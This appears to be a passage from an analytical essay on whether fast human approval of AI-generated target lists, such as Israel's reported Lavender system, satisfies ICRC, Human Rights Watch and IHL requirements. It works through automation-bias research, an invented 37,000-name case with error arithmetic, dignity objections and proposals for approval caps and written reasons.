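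More time had a modest effect in the face-matching experiment, where people changed their answers about three percentage points less often after ten seconds than after two. In the drone experiments, people had unlimited time to decide but still gave way to random advice, because they could check it only against their memory. Extra time is probably more useful if people can spend it looking at other evidence, so the ICRC's demand that officers check other sources may matter more than a pause alone.

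Explanations can improve or worsen people's judgment of a recommendation. More detail made the Israeli participants as willing to approve strikes proposed by software as those proposed by humans. It also led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*. But greater willingness is an improvement only when the target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs prompt users to verify an output independently.

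Better software would make fewer mistakes, but its users might miss more of those that remain. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

### How far the results apply to targeting officers

Most of these participants were students, cadets or online volunteers. Professional analysts have more knowledge and practice, but they also work longer shifts and may have used the same software for months without seeing it fail. Holbrook and colleagues state that they did not try to imitate real military procedures. *Black Box Warfare* was more realistic, using military personnel and a realistic interface, but its participants knew that nobody would die. Low stakes could make people accept advice carelessly, but could also remove the fear of blame that might lead a real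 officer to accept a nomination rather than let a fighter escape.

The order of events also differs. In the drone, aircraft and face-matching experiments, people made their own judgment before seeing the machine's output. An approving officer usually first learns of a person because the software has flagged them. The officer has no earlier judgment to defend, so these experiments may underestimate how much officers would rely on the output.

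No public experiment has reproduced a real targeting cell, with its secret intelligence, division of labour, queue of names and superiors who want results. None of these experiments tested how many nominations an officer can examine properly in an hour, or compared a check of about 20 seconds, as reported from Gaza, with one of several minutes on the same file.

Orders may influence approvals more than the operator's psychology does. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army can instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, which would not be automation bias on the operator's part. They also think the early reports that officers had only seconds to assess Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the important factor was the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted. If an officer approves a weak nomination because a superior has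 set a low standard of proof, training him to question the software will not help unless he also has the authority to refuse.

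## Testing the requirements against a twenty-second approval

Suppose an army's software lists 37,000 people as likely members of an armed group. For each name, an officer sees a score, plays a recording to check that the voice is a man's, and approves the target after 20 seconds. One name in ten is wrong. The case is invented, and its numbers are assumptions taken from the officers who described Lavender, whose account the Israeli army disputes. Could an army keep approving targets this way and still do what the ICRC and others ask?

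### The arithmetic of a short check

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight hours a day would finish in under three days. At ten minutes each, the review takes about 6,170 hours, which 19 officers could complete in six weeks. At a full working day each, it would take about 880 officers the same six weeks, and an army that could not spare them would have to shorten its list.

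If 10 per cent of the names are wrong, the software has misidentified 3,700 people. If reviewers catch a share *d* of these errors, they still approve 3,700 × (1 − *d*) misidentified people for attack. No public study gives *d* for a real targeting unit, so the values below are illustrative.

| Share of errors caught (*d*) | Wrong names removed | Wrong names still approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,700 |
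| 0.1 | 370 | 3,330 |
| 0.5 | 1,850 | 1,850 |
| 0.9 | 3,330 | 370 |

Listening for a male voice can reveal a mistake only when the person listed is a woman. If women made up a tenth of the wrong names, *d* could not exceed 0.1, even if the officer spent ten minutes on the same recording. Extra time helps only if the officer uses it to check something that could show the man is not a fighter, such as who carries the phone now.

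Suppose that spending ten minutes checking each name against other intelligence raised *d* from 0.1 to 0.5. The army would remove another 1,480 wrong names. This would take about 5,960 extra hours of work, or roughly four hours for each wrong name removed. The army would also lose some real targets, because a more suspicious officer rejects more correct names. If he rejected 5 per cent of the 33,300 fighters on the list, 1,665 of them would escape attack, at least for a while.

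### Which requirements the practice breaches

Whether the approval meets the requirements depends largely on what other people did before the name reached the officer. The middle column of the table shows the case as described. The right-hand column shows the same case, except that analysts have already compared the man's score with other intelligence, and the officer takes 20 seconds to sign off their work.

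| Requirement | Officer has only a score and a voice | Analysts have already checked the man |
|---|---|---|
| No output as sole basis | Forbidden | Allowed if the officer knows what they found |
| Human judgment preserved | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Ability to challenge outputs | Discouraged | Little effect |
| Tactical patience | Weakly discouraged | Little effect |
| Training | Left alone | Left alone |
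| Legal review | Depends on the review | Depends on the review |
| After-action review | Left alone at first | Left alone at first |
| Meaningful human control | Forbidden, if the demand covers decision support | Depends on whether the officer can refuse |

The practice most clearly breaches the ICRC's rule against using an output as the sole basis for a legal assessment. The recording is almost no evidence that the man is a fighter, since about half the population has a male voice, though the army might call it a second source. An investigator could prove the breach with a log of the files the officer opened, or with an order telling officers they need not look at the underlying intelligence. The 20 seconds alone would not prove it, since the officer might have read the file the day before.

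The officer also fails to exercise the human judgment that the ICRC wants states to preserve, because he never assesses whether the man is a fighter. This failure is harder to prove, but approval records would help. If one name in ten is wrong and an officer rejects only 1 per cent of names, he catches at most a tenth of the errors.

An officer can press a button marked "challenge" within twenty seconds, but nobody can answer the challenge in that time. Since the ICRC addresses this recommendation to developers, the army could point to the button and say the system complies. Human Rights Watch notes that opacity can come from secrecy rules, missing documents and lack of time as well as from the software. So a program that explains its scores perfectly can still be opaque to an officer who has no time to read the explanation. The relevant evidence is how often officers challenged a nomination,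 how long they waited for an answer, and whether the target stayed in the queue while they waited.

Tactical patience adds little, because the ICRC asks armed forces only to consider it. Training adds even less. An army can teach its officers that people pass their phones to relatives, then give each officer 180 names an hour, which leaves no time to check whether a phone has changed hands. If officers could not explain what the score measures, that would show a breach of the training requirement, but officers who could explain it might approve the same names.

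If an army is legally bound to review new methods of warfare and has not reviewed this one, it breaks the law before its first strike. If it has done the review, but its lawyers assumed that officers would carry out ten-minute checks, cutting those checks to 20 seconds looks like a new use, for which the ICRC requires an updated review.

In a related argument, Human Rights Watch says that an army lacks information it needs to obey the law if it puts a poorly tested system into service. To meet its duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm, an attacker must be able to foresee how its methods will perform. Withdrawing the system later is not enough, because by then the army has tested it on real people. In the invented case, the method is the software and the short check together. A sample showing that 90 per cent of the names are correct tests only the software, so the army would also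 need an estimate of *d*. A reviewer could ask for one, but armies seldom publish their reviews or test results.

After-action reviews would probably come too late for this list. Ten officers could approve all 37,000 names before anyone had properly studied the first strikes. Reviews would protect people only if the army approved names in batches and reviewed the results of each batch before starting the next. A breach would be most evident if an army learned of a serious error rate and carried on without fixing the system.

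A requirement of meaningful human control would forbid twenty-second approvals if it applied to them. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee applies this requirement only to autonomous weapons, while Human Rights Watch extends it to decision support. Human Rights Watch also wants decisions on the use of force to be deliberative and informed, and this officer's are neither. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) likewise argues that some systems reduce the human to a "nominal input" and that a person's authorisation of the strike does not make the judgment meaningful. An investigator would need to know whether the officer had the information, time and authority to refuse a strike, and whether he ever refused one.

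Opinio Juris also describes the use of decision support as an attempt to legitimise controversial AI weapons. That may be some armies' motive, but armies also buy such software because they collect more data than their analysts can read. The more modest claim, that a formal approval can hide an almost automatic attack, does not depend on why the army bought the system.

### Haste that an army creates for itself

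An army could defend the 20 seconds by saying that a longer check was not feasible, since Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires only feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints, but says the idea is "not infinitely elastic". It argues that an army that shortens verification time by choosing an AI-enabled method cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

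Armies often do choose to speed up targeting. Human Rights Watch cites Project Asgard, a prototype targeting system that the British army tested at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the time between finding and attacking a target from hours or days to minutes, as a way of doubling the army's lethality. In the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used Maven together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's pace and scale, while some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

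The argument about self-imposed haste is strong when the target will still be there tomorrow. In the invented case, 19 officers could spend ten minutes on each name and finish within six weeks, and an army that can watch a whole city could probably assign that many. It would have to explain why it preferred to approve the list in three days. The argument is weaker when the enemy sets the pace. Commanders may also reply that speed is a military advantage, because a slow campaign gives fighters time to hide or attack. That can justify faster approval of some targets, but the army would need to identify them.

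States have not settled whether Human Rights Watch is right about the law, but its reading avoids an odd result. If an army's own workload could make checking infeasible, the army would owe civilians less care the more targets it nominated.

### The missing numbers

The ICRC's sixteen recommendations set no minimum time for an approval, no maximum number of approvals per officer and no duty to record why a target was approved. Article 57 sets no such minimum or maximum either.

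There are some near exceptions. The ICRC wants developers to record the limits of their tests, and its after-action reviews could hardly examine how users responded to a system without some record of what those users did. Human Rights Watch comes closest to setting a cap for decision support by saying that speed and scale must stay within users' cognitive capacities. It also asks that systems be traceable, but it gives no number for either demand.

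The Human Rights Committee comes closest to requiring reasons. In paragraph 64 of General comment No. 36, it says states should in general disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including the legal basis for specific attacks and how they identify targets. A state can't reliably disclose this without records. But the comment is not binding, and an army could describe its process in general terms without recording what an officer knew about any particular man.

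Without numerical thresholds in the requirements, an outsider may find a 20-second approval suspicious but can't show a breach from that alone. The outsider would also need to know what the officer had read, what analysts had done and how urgent the attack was, and the army holds all of that information.

### A fighter correctly identified

So far the danger has been that the army kills the wrong person. Suppose instead that a man on the list really is a fighter, whom the army may lawfully attack. He is alone in a building, nobody nearby is at risk, and the officer approves the strike in 20 seconds based on a score and a voice.

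The officer may still have failed in his duty to verify, since he would have approved a civilian with the same score as readily. But that duty exists to protect civilians, and more checking would not have helped the fighter because it would only have confirmed that he was a fighter.

Cross-checking, testing, training about automation bias and after-action reviews all lower the error rate. If the software never made a mistake, an army would have little reason to do any of these things for this man's sake, but human judgment and meaningful human control could still matter. The ICRC objects, partly on ethical grounds, to autonomous weapons that target people, so it seems to think a human decision has value beyond catching errors. An officer who listens for a male voice adds almost none of that value.

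Heyns argues that a human should consider whether killing this particular man is necessary. The officer might ask whether soldiers could capture him, whether he has stopped fighting, or whether his death would achieve anything. IHL does not generally require an officer to ask such questions before attacking an enemy fighter, so the officer would have to consider more under the dignity objection than under the targeting rules.

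Meeting the dignity objection does not necessarily take more time. An officer could spend ten minutes confirming a man's identity from several sources and never consider sparing him. A colleague who already knows another man's file well could decide in 20 seconds that the attack is justified. The slow officer does more for accuracy, but the quick one comes closer to what Heyns wanted. A rule that every approval must last ten minutes would favour the slow officer and could leave the dignity objection unanswered.

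The ICRC's advice on tactical patience is more promising in this respect because it is meant to allow time for deliberation. But an army could spend all the added time confirming identities. To answer the dignity objection, the army would have to tell officers that they may reject a lawful target because the killing seems unnecessary, and accept their decision when they do.

Sceptics will repeat that an artillery crew considers none of this before shelling a trench. One possible answer is that an army that targets a man by name makes a claim about him in particular, so it can ask whether that claim is a good enough reason to kill him, while a gunner who doesn't know who is in the trench can't. This explains why individual targeting might require considering each person individually, but it also implies that an army could escape the duty by learning less about the people it attacks. It is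 hard to believe that shelling strangers shows them more respect than targeting them by name.

### The argument that speed and scale are the problem

Some scholars doubt that better checks can make high-speed targeting acceptable. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, a piece about the Israeli system Gospel, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argued that people should take little comfort from the presence of a human. In their view, what matters is humanity in the sense of "a commitment to decency and restraint". They think that both the purpose and the outcome of such systems is to expand the list of targets rather than refine it.

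They draw on Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes by which people lose their inhibitions against mass violence. In authorisation, people defer to a superior and take part without really making a decision. Routinisation breaks the action into repeated steps, so that a moral question could arise at fewer moments and people attend to the details of the task instead of its meaning. Dehumanisation deprives the victims of human status, so that ordinary moral restraints no longer seem to apply to them.

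The invented case shows all three. If superiors have told the officer to treat the list as an order, he can think of the decision as theirs. He repeats one small task thousands of times, focusing on the pitch of a voice. He knows the man as a score. All of this holds even when the score is right, so the argument also covers a correctly identified fighter. Renic and Schwarz add that the process puts the officer's own moral agency at risk as well as devaluing the people he approves for attack.

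The pair had first made the argument at length about autonomous weapons in *Crimes of Dispassion*, a journal article that examined the history of systematic killing. They later applied it to Gospel, a system in which humans still made the decisions.

Kelman's account may not apply fully to lawful targeting, because he was explaining atrocities, in which the violence was criminal from the start. Soldiers also follow routines in lawful operations, and a practised routine can prevent mistakes. Renic and Schwarz do not measure how restraint changes as the number of approvals rises. Researchers could do so in an exercise, for example by checking whether officers let through more doubtful targets after 500 approvals than after 50. In Gaza, the effects of the software are also hard to separate from those of policy. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the army had explicitly given up a more restrictive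 approach to targeting, but they argue that restoring the old restrictions would not automatically remove the problems of systems built for speed and scale.

If they are right, training and better interfaces will achieve little, because an officer with 180 names an hour still has no opportunity to make a moral decision. Reducing the number of names would achieve more. Nadibaidze and colleagues, including the international relations scholar Ingvild Bode, are less pessimistic. They think practical guidance and training can help secure a "qualitatively high level" of human judgment. They also recommend international work on the human role, through binding rules, standards that grow out of practice, or both.

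### Replies in defence of fast approval

A commander could object that timing only the last step is misleading. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe targeting as a many-stage process in which different people may designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve a target. A judge may sign an order in 20 seconds after spending weeks on the case, and an army can similarly spread its judgment over a team.

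This reply succeeds when somebody in the team has judged the particular man. It fails in the hypothetical case because software has taken over the stages at which analysts used to make that judgment. Investigators could test the reply by asking who decided that this man was a fighter, and on what evidence. If the analyst relied on the software, the officer on the analyst, and the pilot on the officer, then the team did not share the judgment, because each person assumed that somebody else had made it.

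A fixed minimum time would be arbitrary, as defenders of flexible rules point out. A nine-minute review can be as careful as a ten-minute one, and bored officers would wait out the time without checking anything. But governments have good reason to set similarly arbitrary limits on how long lorry drivers and pilots may work, because a clear limit is easier to enforce than a duty not to be tired.

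Numerical thresholds can also do harm. US forces used to set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The threshold was meant to prompt closer scrutiny, but critics feared that commanders would come to regard any lower number of deaths as acceptable. A ten-minute rule could create a similar problem if armies treated spending ten minutes as proof of care.

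Some fast approvals are plainly lawful, such as one for a strike on a rocket crew about to fire on a town. Any limit therefore needs an exception for urgent threats, and armies would be tempted to apply that exception to every target. Requiring an officer to name the threat each time he used the exception would make this harder, because he would struggle to name one for a man asleep at his usual address.

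The last reply is that people rushed decisions about targets long before AI, and often made them badly. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar point in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), where he asks whether critics of these weapons reject any comparison between machines and human soldiers or just expect the machines always to do worse. He quotes Schwarz and Renic as calling a "side-by-side comparison" unproductive for the moral and legal debate, but finds that at other times they seem to argue that the machines could never comply with the law.

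Heller is right that an accuracy argument needs a comparison. If hurried analysts misidentify 20 per cent of their targets and the software 10 per cent, replacing the analysts halves the error rate. But the comparison must also include the number of people listed. Suppose the analysts can produce only 1,000 names. They would wrongly list 200 people, while the software, with its 37,000 names, would wrongly list 3,700. The figures for the analysts are invented, but they show how a more accurate tool can lead to more wrongful deaths if an army uses it to attack more people.

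The comparison weakens the dignity objection less. If it is wrong to kill someone without considering him, then earlier armies were also wrong to do so in haste when analysts selected targets by hand. A critic who accepts this cannot claim that AI created the problem, only that it lets armies repeat it much more often.

### Limits on volume, time and records

Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign propose the strictest limit, an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". That would end the practice in the invented case. Its effect on more careful armies is less clear, because an analyst may get a lead from software and then justify the targeting decision entirely with other evidence. States would have to decide whether the software still counts as the basis for that decision.

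A cap on approvals, modelled on the ICRC's proposed limit on the number of attacks by an autonomous weapon, would be less drastic. An army could set the cap by giving officers lists containing known errors, varying the pace, and finding the point at which they begin to miss too many. Suppose they caught 60 per cent of the errors at 20 names a day but only 15 per cent at 200. The evidence would then support a cap of 20, and the army would need 1,850 officer-days to get through 37,000 names. How many missed errors are too many would remain a moral and political choice, but the army would have to make it openly.

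Time limits would work better if they varied with the target. An army could require a pause before any attack on a person at home, where a mistake is likely to kill a family, and none before an attack on a tank in open country. It could also require officers to stop at fixed points in the process to make the legal assessment, with longer stops where more civilians are at risk. To prevent officers from merely waiting, the rule could require a specific check before they continue, such as consulting a source that does not depend on the same phone records.

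Written reasons may be the most useful of these measures. Before approving a name, the officer would state in a sentence or two why he believes the man is a fighter, what he consulted besides the score, and why the army should attack now. At two minutes a name, this would add about 1,230 hours for the whole list. Some officers would paste in the same sentence every time, but thousands of identical entries would be good evidence that nobody was judging the cases. Human Rights Watch asks states to develop common good practices on auditing and post-action review, and the written reasons would give auditors a record to examine.

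Requiring written reasons also bears more directly on the dignity objection than a cap or a time requirement does. In 2018 the ICRC tied moral responsibility to an attacker's ability to justify an attack, and an officer who has to write a justification must at least look for one. If the form also required the officer to explain why the man should not be spared, the officer would face the question that Heyns thought only a human could answer. An officer who found nothing to write except the score would have a reason to reject the name.
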